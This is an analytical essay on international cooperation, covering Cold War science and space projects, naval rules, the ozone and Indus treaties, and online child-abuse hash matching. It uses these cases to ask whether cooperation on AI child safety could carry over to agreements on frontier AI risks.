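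Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the WHO's smallpox eradication programme from Geneva. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in the job, but Dmitry Venediktov, who led their delegation, told Henderson that they had looked into him and would support him fully. When some Soviet vaccine was poor, Henderson raised the problem privately and the two sides fixed it. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples. The historian Erez Manela suspects that Henderson later made the relationship sound smoother than it was, but agrees that the campaign could hardly have succeeded without both countries. He thinks it helped that political leaders lost interest once they had approved the campaign, which left middle-ranking officials to do the work. The WHO also gave the superpowers a neutral place to work and took credit that neither would have given the other.

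Meanwhile, other Soviet scientists were turning smallpox into a weapon. According to Slair, a senior official of the Soviet biological warfare programme revealed in 1992 that it had developed a highly lethal strain and secretly stored a large amount of virus. More than a decade of contact between American and Soviet smallpox experts had neither stopped nor exposed this work. The campaign's success made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and new generations grew up without immunity.

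Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, halfway through the smallpox campaign, so the campaign could have contributed to it. But the convention had no inspectorate and didn't use the campaign's staff or laboratories, and the Soviet Union broke it. The campaign's influence stayed within public health, where Bristol credits it with leading to the WHO's immunisation programme for poorer countries. The two governments had contributed money, vaccine and some prestige to the campaign, but had not shared military secrets.

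The smallpox campaign gives reason to doubt that officials who cooperate on child safety will come to trust one another on AI-assisted biological attacks. Henderson and Venediktov could work together because their governments kept the campaign separate from the Cold War, but that separation also kept the two men out of weapons policy. A child-safety network that succeeds by staying out of security disputes may have just as little influence on those disputes.

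### Apollo–Soyuz and the end of détente

Space cooperation was far more visible. American presidents had offered it since the 1950s, hoping it would improve relations in other areas. Soviet officials usually answered that disarmament had to come first. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 study for the US Congress, covers two decades of these exchanges and the small, mostly disappointing projects that accompanied them. For example, the weather data shared under a 1962 agreement arrived late and was of poor quality.

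In May 1970 the Soviet side accepted an American proposal for a common docking system, which would let each country rescue the other's crews. It's unclear why. Soviet spacecraft had had trouble docking, so the engineers may have wanted help, but the two governments had also begun talks on limiting nuclear weapons and relations were improving. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's foreign policy adviser, told officials at NASA, the US space agency, "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do," according to Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’*.

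Nixon and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, signed a five-year space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972. American and Soviet engineers then designed the docking equipment together, and on 17 July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked 225 kilometres above the Earth. For two days the crews visited each other and ran five joint experiments while television audiences around the world watched. The flight cost the United States about $214 million, plus about $100 million in leftover Apollo equipment. Critics called it a "costly space circus" and complained that America had paid for the Soviet Union to look like its technological equal. Supporters thought it had made the Soviet space programme more open.

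Joint spaceflight depended heavily on politics. In May 1977 the two countries renewed their space agreement for five years and began planning to dock the American space shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station, perhaps in 1981. By 1978 they were quarrelling over human rights, and the White House, unsure that it wanted another high-profile joint mission, gradually dropped the plan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and martial law in Poland two years later, the United States let the agreement lapse in 1982 as a sanction.

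Some of the work continued after the agreement ended, especially where other countries were involved. A satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress kept running because Canada and France were also members. Scientists arranged through West Germany and Hungary for American instruments to fly on Soviet probes to Halley's Comet. American medical devices flew on a Soviet satellite in 1983 under plans made before the agreement ended. In each case researchers kept working together after their governments had lost interest, but on a small scale and only in science.

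NASA's *The Apollo-Soyuz Test Project* treats the 1975 flight as the start of a partnership that continued with the shuttle's visits to the Russian station Mir and then the International Space Station. Engineers did develop the flight's docking mechanism into the one that shuttles used at Mir. But the Mir visits came twenty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia needed money and partners. The historian John Logsdon, quoted by Inverse, called the 1972 agreement "a first step in a long process" with many delays.

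Apollo–Soyuz came too late to have caused the cooperation on weapons. Nixon and the Soviet leadership signed their first nuclear arms agreements in the same week as the space agreement, three years before the spacecraft docked. The flight marked an improvement in relations that had already happened. It committed neither government to much beyond the expense, and both valued it mainly as a symbol, so it was easy to give up when relations worsened.

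### Rules for warships

One day after the space agreement, at the same Moscow summit, the US navy secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two navies' ships and aircraft had been following, buzzing and sometimes colliding with each other. The United States had proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval officers needed only two nine-day sessions to reach agreement because they kept to practical questions and avoided political publicity.

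Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists the main rules, which are modest: ships must stay well clear of one another, must not disrupt the other side's formations, and must keep a safe distance when spying. A treaty summary from the Federation of American Scientists describes the supporting procedures. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report incidents through the naval attachés in each other's capitals and meet once a year to review complaints. In 1973 the two sides also promised not to make mock attacks on each other's civilian ships.

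The annual meeting faced its hardest test in spring 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that postponing it would let the Soviet Union say the United States had breached the agreement, and that the meeting existed to deal with violations like those the Navy alleged. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

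The Americans refused the lavish outings that usually came with these visits. Their Soviet hosts were hurt and pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings continued without the outings under President Ronald Reagan. In 1983 his navy secretary, John Lehman, a critic of the Soviet Union, said that the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, the Soviets stopped it, and the Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

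Both navies therefore gave up a small but real freedom to intimidate each other at close range. The arrangement also spread, but mostly to other countries with the same problem. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members that eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union. Negotiators of the later agreements could follow the American text, which probably saved them time, although any state whose ships met the Soviet fleet had its own reasons to want rules. In 1989, during another thaw, the superpowers adopted related rules for their armed forces more generally. The annual meetings never turned into negotiations over the fleets' size or weapons.

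This is contained cooperation, and it was enough for its purpose. An officer who misread a manoeuvre could have started a war, and the agreement made that less likely. It also shows that states can start with a dangerous problem without first cooperating on a harmless one. The two navies chose the part of the problem where neither benefited from disorder. A narrow agreement on reporting serious AI incidents could work in the same way, without an earlier agreement on child safety.

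### Pugwash and the contacts that lasted

The Pugwash Conferences provide better evidence than any of the official projects that personal trust might carry over. These meetings began in 1957, when the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. The scientists attended as individuals, although the Soviet government chose its delegates and watched them closely. At first, American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to talk about security.

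The best-known success of cooperation between American and Soviet scientists concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists had come to think these defences were dangerous for two reasons. A country facing a missile shield could build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, a country with a shield would also have more reason to attack first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened reply. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes how the Americans made this argument to Soviet colleagues in talks in 1964 and proposed a treaty. In 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites.

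The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that the scientists had a significant influence on Soviet policy. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checked each step of his argument and found weaker evidence for the steps closer to the Soviet leadership. Strong evidence shows that the scientists came to trust one another and that some Soviet participants changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation, for instance, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Soviet scientists also had access to Brezhnev and other leaders, but few records show what the scientists told them.

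It is even harder to say whether the scientists' advice was needed. Soviet leaders wanted an arms agreement to improve relations, and they may already have concluded that missile defences did not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' argument was decisive. Rani also finds no sign that trust among scientists led to trust between the two governments.

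The contacts lasted into the 1980s. Jeremy Stone, an American arms control advocate, had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty limiting missile defences. When Reagan wanted to build such defences in the 1980s, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Stone drafted a reply saying they had not, and an invitation to Moscow followed within weeks, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. The committee's chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, soon became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August, and in 1986 Velikhov was at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan with an American scientist, Thomas Cochran.

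A relationship built in the 1960s was still usable twenty years later, after détente had collapsed, but it could influence policy only under a leader who wanted to listen. Velikhov had American contacts before 1985, but Soviet policy on testing changed only when Gorbachev came to power. Pugwash is also weak support for starting with an easy subject, because its members talked about nuclear weapons from the first meeting.

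### Which way causation runs

Cooperation and good relations tended to appear together. Cooperation may have built trust, but better relations may also have made cooperation possible. Rani calls this the endogeneity problem, and counting meetings and later agreements cannot solve it.

The dates mostly support the view that politics came before technical cooperation. Zhdanov went to Minneapolis because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence". The American and Soviet positions on nuclear safeguards converged after the Cuban crisis frightened both governments. The space and naval agreements came out of the same summit as the first limits on nuclear arms. In 1985 Soviet officials still openly insisted that military questions, above all Reagan's missile defence plan, be settled before any large joint project in space.

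However, cooperation did not depend entirely on political relations. The naval meetings and work against the spread of nuclear weapons continued after détente ended. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, who study non-proliferation, argue in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* that the non-proliferation work was largely unaffected by the two countries' other disputes. In their most striking example, from August 1977, when the shuttle–Salyut plan was about to run into trouble, the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States, probably at some risk to a spy. American and allied pressure then halted the preparations, although South Africa went on to build six bombs.

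Potter and Bidgood give much of the credit to personal relationships. Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the two sides, became friends and settled the scope of IAEA inspections on a hike by Lake Geneva. Timerbaev later wrote of their "deep mutual trust". He went on to work with Americans on nuclear export controls in the 1970s and at a review of the treaty in 1985. This is the strongest evidence from the period that trust built between officials in one negotiation can last and help in later work.

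This case is limited evidence that friendship caused the agreement. Neither government wanted more nuclear powers, and Timerbaev and Bunn were working out how to achieve a goal their superiors had already set. Two negotiators who disliked each other might have reached the same agreement more slowly, or with a worse inspection clause. Participants also tend to remember friendships as more important than they were, as Henderson may have done with smallpox. Still, if friendship produced a good inspection clause sooner, it helped in the way the weak claim predicts.

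Shared interest better explains which projects survived. Each navy was safer while the rules at sea held, and each superpower was safer with fewer nuclear states. A joint space flight gave them prestige, which lost its value once each wanted to be seen standing up to the other. Cooperation on child safety may last because governments want to protect children however they feel about their rivals. But a project that survives a quarrel does not necessarily lead to cooperation on other subjects. The relationships that later helped with nuclear weapons, from Pugwash to the hike in Geneva, had all begun among people working on nuclear weapons. Henderson had excellent contacts in Moscow, but nobody used them to ask about smallpox as a weapon. The United States and China have begun to discuss severe AI risks directly, and the Cold War record gives more reason to keep those specialists talking than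 to expect child-safety officials to bring about cooperation on those risks.

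## Ozone and river agreements, 1960 to 2026

Much of the cooperation between the superpowers required little sacrifice, and governments dropped some of it when relations soured. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, required more of their members. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have almost ended the use of a profitable group of chemicals. The Indus treaty kept two enemies sharing water for 65 years. If success at one task makes states more willing to take on another, both treaties should have had some effect outside their own fields.

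### How the ozone treaty works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and especially spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) attributes what followed mainly to national interest. American consumers cut their demand for CFC sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them without waiting for other countries. Americans had therefore already borne the costs of a ban when their government began to support international controls in 1983. The European Community refused to adopt a similar ban. Britain earned substantial foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical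 Industries, one of the world's largest producers.

In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By 1986 American manufacturers, led by DuPont, were making progress on substitutes, which would sell better if CFCs disappeared everywhere. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut them by 95% and a European proposal for a freeze.

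The negotiators also had to deal with countries that might stay out and take over the trade. Under the treaty's trade rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing them from non-members. A non-member was exempt from the bans if it proved that it kept to the treaty's limits. Staying out therefore brought little advantage, and it became less attractive as more countries joined.

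Developing countries had a different objection. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. The treaty gave poorer members ten extra years to comply and a fund, paid for by richer members, to help them switch to other chemicals. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million.

Members can also tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty. When they bring forward the deadline for a gas already on the list, the decision binds everyone. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for all members the following September. To add a new gas, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the trade bans apply to each gas separately, so a country that rejects the limits on one gas counts as a non-member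 for that gas and loses the trade in it.

In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and they later added other gases. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

They made their most ambitious addition in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. Consumption of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, largely because of the ozone treaty. Under the amendment, richer countries will cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

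This is close to a textbook case of Haas's functional spillover, since one agreement created a problem that the same members then had to solve. It also does well on three of the four questions, because the amendment came later, reused the treaty's fund and trade rules, and requires costly changes. The fourth is less certain. Governments might have limited HFCs anyway, because the climate treaties already covered these gases. But the Ozone Secretariat argues that the ozone treaty's limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' controls on emissions.

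The treaty still has problems. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $335 million carried over. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The lower sum may be partly a response to the previous round, when members provided nearly $1 billion and much of it went unspent. Scientists have also found that atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report, and members could not agree on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade.

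### Why the same states failed at Kyoto

Climate change looked like the obvious next task. Greenhouse gases and CFCs both come from many countries and stay in the air for a long time, and rich countries had released most of both. Negotiators followed the pattern of the ozone agreements, signing a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with numerical targets at Kyoto in 1997. They again asked less of developing countries, which this time accepted no emission limits.

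Several governments switched sides when negotiations moved from ozone to climate. The United States had pushed hardest for the ozone treaty but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, while Britain and its European partners moved from resisting limits to demanding them. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. A decade of successful cooperation on ozone did not make American senators more willing to accept limits on greenhouse gases.

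Sunstein attributes the difference to what each treaty seemed to offer the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion in benefits for the same cost. For Kyoto, Sunstein uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which imply that the United States would gain $12 billion and pay $325 billion, in 1990 dollars, if everyone complied. If it acted alone, it would pay the same amount for roughly no benefit.

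The benefits differed so much because officials expected skin cancer from ozone loss to kill over five million Americans by 2165, while Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

These figures almost fill a payoff table, which shows what a country gains or loses from each choice, depending on what others do. The missing entry is what the United States would have gained by doing nothing while others made cuts. Subtracting the benefits of American action alone from the benefits of action by everyone gives a rough estimate of $2,202 billion for ozone and $12 billion for Kyoto. The last two rows of the table show an invented case with two countries. A country that exercises restraint loses 10 points, and its restraint gives each country 6 points.

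| Case | The country's choice | Others restrain themselves | Others do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, United States ($ billion) | Restraint | +3,554 | +1,352 |
| Ozone, United States ($ billion) | No restraint | +2,202 | 0 |
| Kyoto, United States ($ billion) | Restraint | −313 | −325 |
| Kyoto, United States ($ billion) | No restraint | +12 | 0 |
| Invented case (points) | Restraint | +2 | −4 |
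| Invented case (points) | No restraint | +6 | 0 |

Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals left the United States $1,352 billion better off whatever other countries did. This figure assumes that American cuts were worth the same whether or not others joined, but the United States would still have gained if its cuts had been worth a small fraction of that. Cutting greenhouse gases under Kyoto would have left the United States $325 billion worse off whatever others did, and it would have lost money even if every country had complied.

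The invented case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by avoiding restraint whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to none. A treaty with penalties can solve this. If a trade ban takes 5 points from a non-member, staying out while the other country restrains itself brings 1 point instead of 6, less than the 2 points from joining. A country that acts alone still loses 4 points, so the two have to start together. Kyoto had no trade penalties, and on these figures a penalty would have had to cost the United States more than $325 billion to change its choice.

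The dollar figures are open to dispute. The ozone estimate depends on counting benefits to people far in the future almost as fully as benefits today. The estimated cost of Kyoto to the United States ranged from $852 billion, if countries could not trade emission permits, to $91 billion, if they could trade them worldwide. Other economists expected much more damage from climate change than Nordhaus and Boyer did. But Sunstein's argument only requires that American officials and senators thought Kyoto was a bad bargain, and the votes suggest they did.

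Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated the size of the task, because far more activities cause climate change and the remedies must go much deeper. This point is fair, since companies could replace a family of chemicals without changing how people lived, but most of the economy ran on fossil fuels. It also strengthens the case against expecting success on ozone to lead to success on climate.

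Sunstein hoped that worldwide trading in emission permits would make a climate agreement more attractive. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed that trading would lower the total cost but doubted that it would much change who benefited. Nordhaus and Boyer had projected that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.93% of its national income and Africa 3.91%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, therefore had relatively little to gain from cutting their own emissions.

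The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, for a second time in January 2026 and announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention, according to Harvard EELP, a university programme on environmental law. But in October 2026 every UN member, including the United States, still belonged to the ozone treaty.

### A river treaty that outlasted three wars

When Britain divided the Indian subcontinent in 1947, the new border cut across the Indus and its tributaries. India and Pakistan negotiated for nine years, with help from the World Bank, before signing a treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) recalls that Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, said the treaty mattered less for its material benefits than for its psychological and emotional ones. In other words, he hoped that the trust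 would extend to other issues between the two countries.

Pakistan received the three western rivers, which carry about 80% of the water. India received the three eastern rivers and limited rights to irrigate, generate power and store water on the western ones. The treaty set up a joint commission of engineers, but it did not put the basin under a common authority like the one in Tennessee that Mitrany used as a model. Each country could build most of its canals and dams on its own, so the two governments had few decisions to make together.

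This probably helped the treaty survive, but it also gave the two countries few chances to build trust. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but none of this ended the water arrangements. They never settled their dispute over Kashmir, through which the western rivers flow. The engineers had no influence on the conflict, just as Henderson's smallpox experts had none on Soviet weapons laboratories.

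On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan-backed terrorism and announced the next day that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance", a term the treaty does not use. According to Business Today (2026), India has said the suspension will last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ends its support for cross-border terrorism. India had been unhappy with the treaty for years, so the attack may not have been its only reason for suspending it.

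Pakistan asked a court of arbitration in The Hague to rule on the treaty's status. On 31 August 2026 the arbitrators decided unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force (Bhutta, 2026, *Hague court upends India's IWT move*). They also restricted building work at Ratle, an Indian hydropower project on one of the western rivers, until a neutral expert gives a final decision, expected in July 2027 (Nukta, *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*). India considers the court illegally constituted and said the ruling would not affect its projects, The Wire reported. In October 2026, Business Standard's *The river in between* described India's terms as unchanged.

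The suspension has not yet given India much more water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) found that the suspension had given India more freedom to work on river projects, but that large-scale storage or diversion was still years away.

Hoffmann had warned that quarrels over high politics could spread to practical cooperation, and this happened on the Indus. Pakistan depended on the treaty more than India did, so India could use threats to the treaty as leverage. A child-safety body that relied on one country's AI developers for access would give that country the same kind of leverage.

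### Widening within a field and across fields

The Kigali Amendment and the Kyoto Protocol both tried to limit greenhouse gases, but Kigali succeeded and Kyoto largely failed. The subject of an agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether cooperation will extend to it, and states' incentives are a better one. Extending cooperation to a new product or harm widens it within a field if the states that have to restrain themselves face roughly the same incentives as before, and spreads it across fields if their incentives are different.

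By this definition, Kigali was mostly widening within a field. HFCs were a climate problem, but they came from the same industries as CFCs, substitutes existed for many uses, and an existing fund could help poorer countries pay. Kyoto, by contrast, required states to limit the energy use on which their economies ran. The Indus treaty could have widened within its field, to joint management of floods or groundwater, but Nehru wanted it to improve relations between two hostile states, a much harder task.

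Most child-safety rules for AI resemble the American ban on CFC sprays because they protect a country's own children even if its neighbours do nothing, and they give rivals little or no advantage. Governments need one another's help to remove CSAM because it crosses borders, but their incentives are much the same. An agreement on chatbots could therefore widen to include connected toys or classroom software. The ozone treaty is a good model for this because it provides help for poorer members and regular meetings where members can tighten the rules.

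Limits on frontier models could hurt a state much more if its rivals did not adopt them too. This problem could resemble either Kyoto or the prisoner's dilemma, depending on how likely and how severe governments think a disaster would be. The United States and China expected to suffer relatively little from climate change, but an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system could do great harm in the country that developed the model. If governments believe that, their problem is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, which a treaty with good enforcement can solve. Trade bans would help only in part, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally without selling it.

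Advocates of carry-over can reply that some frontier safeguards also benefit those who adopt them. A developer that protects its model's parameters from theft protects its own lead as well as the public. A government that requires models to refuse help with biological weapons makes its own citizens safer, and business customers have good reason to avoid AI agents that ignore their instructions. States could adopt such measures without trusting their rivals, and an agreement could still add much. On the American estimates, the United States gained about 2.6 times as much from everyone cutting CFCs as it would have from cutting them by itself.

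This is a good reason to begin with those safeguards, but the reply has limits. A refusal to help with biological weapons is worth much less if an attacker can get the same help from a foreign open-weight model. A country is also unlikely to benefit overall from holding back a finished model for months while a competitor sells its own, unless the model is dangerous enough to harm the country that releases it.

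Costs can also fall. Limiting CFCs was cheaper than officials had expected because companies found new substitutes. In the invented case, suppose restraint lost a country 5 points instead of 10. The country would get 1 point by acting alone, compared with 0 if neither acted, and 7 if both acted, compared with 6 if only the other did. It would then do better by acting, whatever the other country did. Inspectors and contracts carried over from child safety could make it cheaper to oversee frontier models, but the savings would come mostly from testing. They would not remove a government's fear of falling behind a rival, which is probably the larger obstacle to an agreement.

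## Cooperation against child abuse material online, 1996 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol grew to cover a new gas because its members' incentives stayed roughly the same. The campaign against child sexual abuse material is a closer comparison for AI because cooperation started with protecting children. Over thirty years, charities, police forces and internet companies built a system for finding abuse images. Companies and governments then tried to extend it to terrorist videos, computer crime in general and private messages, with very different results.

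### Hotlines and police databases

British internet providers voluntarily founded the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996, after the London police warned them that they could be prosecuted over abuse images in the discussion groups they carried. The foundation runs a hotline to which anyone can report a suspicious page. In 2025 its staff assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to child sexual abuse material, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Assessors grade every image by eye. British police also use the results, through a database described in the foundation's *All-time hash data*. A wider network, INHOPE, links 57 such hotlines in 52 countries. These hotlines exchanged over 4.7 million suspected records in 2025, according to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*.

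The largest reporting system is the CyberTipline, opened in 1998 by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity that receives federal money. American law requires companies to report CSAM when they become aware of it, though not to search for it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year, with 61.8 million files attached.

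These figures are not counts of children or crimes. Fewer than half of the images and just over a quarter of the videos were unique, because offenders share the same files for years. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over two decades. The total also depends heavily on five companies, which sent over 75% of the reports. Another 1.1 million reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected CSAM in AI training data. Those reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim.

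The next stage is finding the child, and Interpol, the international police organisation, runs a database for this. Investigators upload images, and comparison software shows them whether police in another country have already identified the victim or whether the pictures share features with others. The database holds over six million images and videos, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation*. Since 2011 it has helped police in 75 countries to identify 65,181 victims and 26,840 offenders, INTERPOL (2026) reported in September. Nearly 5,800 of those victims were identified in the first seven months of 2026, which is perhaps the best evidence that the cooperation works.

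Much of the system became international without a treaty. In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC now has arrangements with police in 170 countries and territories. One American law had this effect because the largest internet companies were American. Frontier AI developers are also concentrated in a few countries, so a reporting duty in one of them could help many other countries. But those countries would depend on a law they cannot vote on, as Pakistan depended on a treaty that India could suspend.

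### How hash matching works

Hotlines could not keep up with copies. An ordinary digital fingerprint, or hash, matches only exact copies of a file, so an offender could defeat it by resizing a picture or saving it in another format. In December 2009 Microsoft (2009) announced that it was giving PhotoDNA to NCMEC. This tool, which Microsoft had developed with Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, still recognises a picture after small changes. Microsoft has never published the full method, but Steinebach (2024) reconstructed its probable steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. Those steps, combined with NCMEC's procedures, are as follows.

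1. Analysts look at an image at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM.
2. Software turns the image grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes most of the detail.
3. It divides the small image into 36 overlapping squares and measures how sharply the brightness changes in four directions within each. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255, which together form the hash.
4. NCMEC adds the hash to a list that it shares with companies.
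5. When a user uploads a photograph, the company calculates its 144 numbers and compares them with every hash on the list.
6. If two hashes are close enough, the company treats the photograph as a match, removes it and reports it.

The software measures the distance between two hashes by subtracting each number in one from its counterpart in the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If the hash of a copied picture differs from the original's in ten of the 144 numbers, by 20 each time, the distance is the square root of 10 × 20², or about 63. A company would catch this copy if it set its limit for a match at 75, but not if it set it at 50.

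Steinebach tested this choice by altering 2,000 photographs, each 400 pixels long, and checking how many of the copies PhotoDNA recognised.

| Largest distance accepted | Heavily compressed | Shrunk to half size | One row and column cropped | Four rows and columns cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 47.2% | 42.5% | 22.8% | 0% |
| 75 | 75.3% | 73.2% | 65.7% | 3.2% |

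Compression has little effect on matching once the distance limit is generous, but cropping is a serious weakness. Steinebach had to accept distances of 225 to 250 to reliably recognise copies that had lost nine rows and columns. A looser limit makes two unrelated pictures more likely to match.

Even a low rate of false matches matters because companies check so many photographs. If they check a billion a day and one in a million is falsely matched, they flag a thousand innocent pictures a day. NCMEC has put PhotoDNA's rate below one in a trillion, which would mean a false match about every three years at that volume. Steinebach doubts that anyone measured a rate that low. Other researchers have deliberately built pairs of different images with matching hashes.

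Hash matching has been successful for known images. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had chosen to use the list. But hash matching misses photographs of new abuse and new AI images, and it needs access to the picture, which end-to-end encryption prevents.

The system has also made mistakes. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation put the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions on its blocking list. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users lost the ability to edit any page on the site. The legal scholar Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, treats this as an early warning about central lists that outsiders cannot inspect. Douek still thinks most people accepted the risk for child abuse material because the harm was so great, the category so specific and the agreement on both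 nearly universal.

### From abuse images to terrorist videos

Terrorist groups were posting recruitment and execution videos on the large platforms by the mid-2010s. The companies already had a tool for removing known images but hesitated to use it. Executives told reporters that nobody agreed on what counted as terrorist material, and one predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once a central database existed. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to regulate companies that took no voluntary action, and the companies changed their minds.

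In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes in a joint statement, which Google published as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to run the work. The forum became an independent non-profit after a gunman murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and broadcast the attack live.

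This is carry-over in the strict sense, because the companies reused the method and said so. Facebook had used PhotoDNA since 2010 and Twitter since 2011. Some of the same people were also involved. Farid built a similar tool for extremist videos in 2016 and urged companies to adopt it, and in 2024 Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, Courtney Gregoire, chaired the forum's board.

At the end of 2024 the forum had 33 members and about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025). Seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). The forum also runs an alert system for attacks that perpetrators film or broadcast, which it used fourteen times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, in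 Tech Policy Press, calls this system a marked improvement on the late 2010s. Douek notes that others credited it with keeping footage of a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral.

The original system was acceptable partly because CSAM is clearly defined, but terrorist content is not. Nearly every country bans CSAM, and a picture of abuse is harmful wherever it appears, whereas a video of an execution may be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another. Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. The forum began with groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which mainly covered al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and later added categories of behaviour. About 76% of the hashes that carry a behaviour label now fall under "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that Douek has criticised as unclear.

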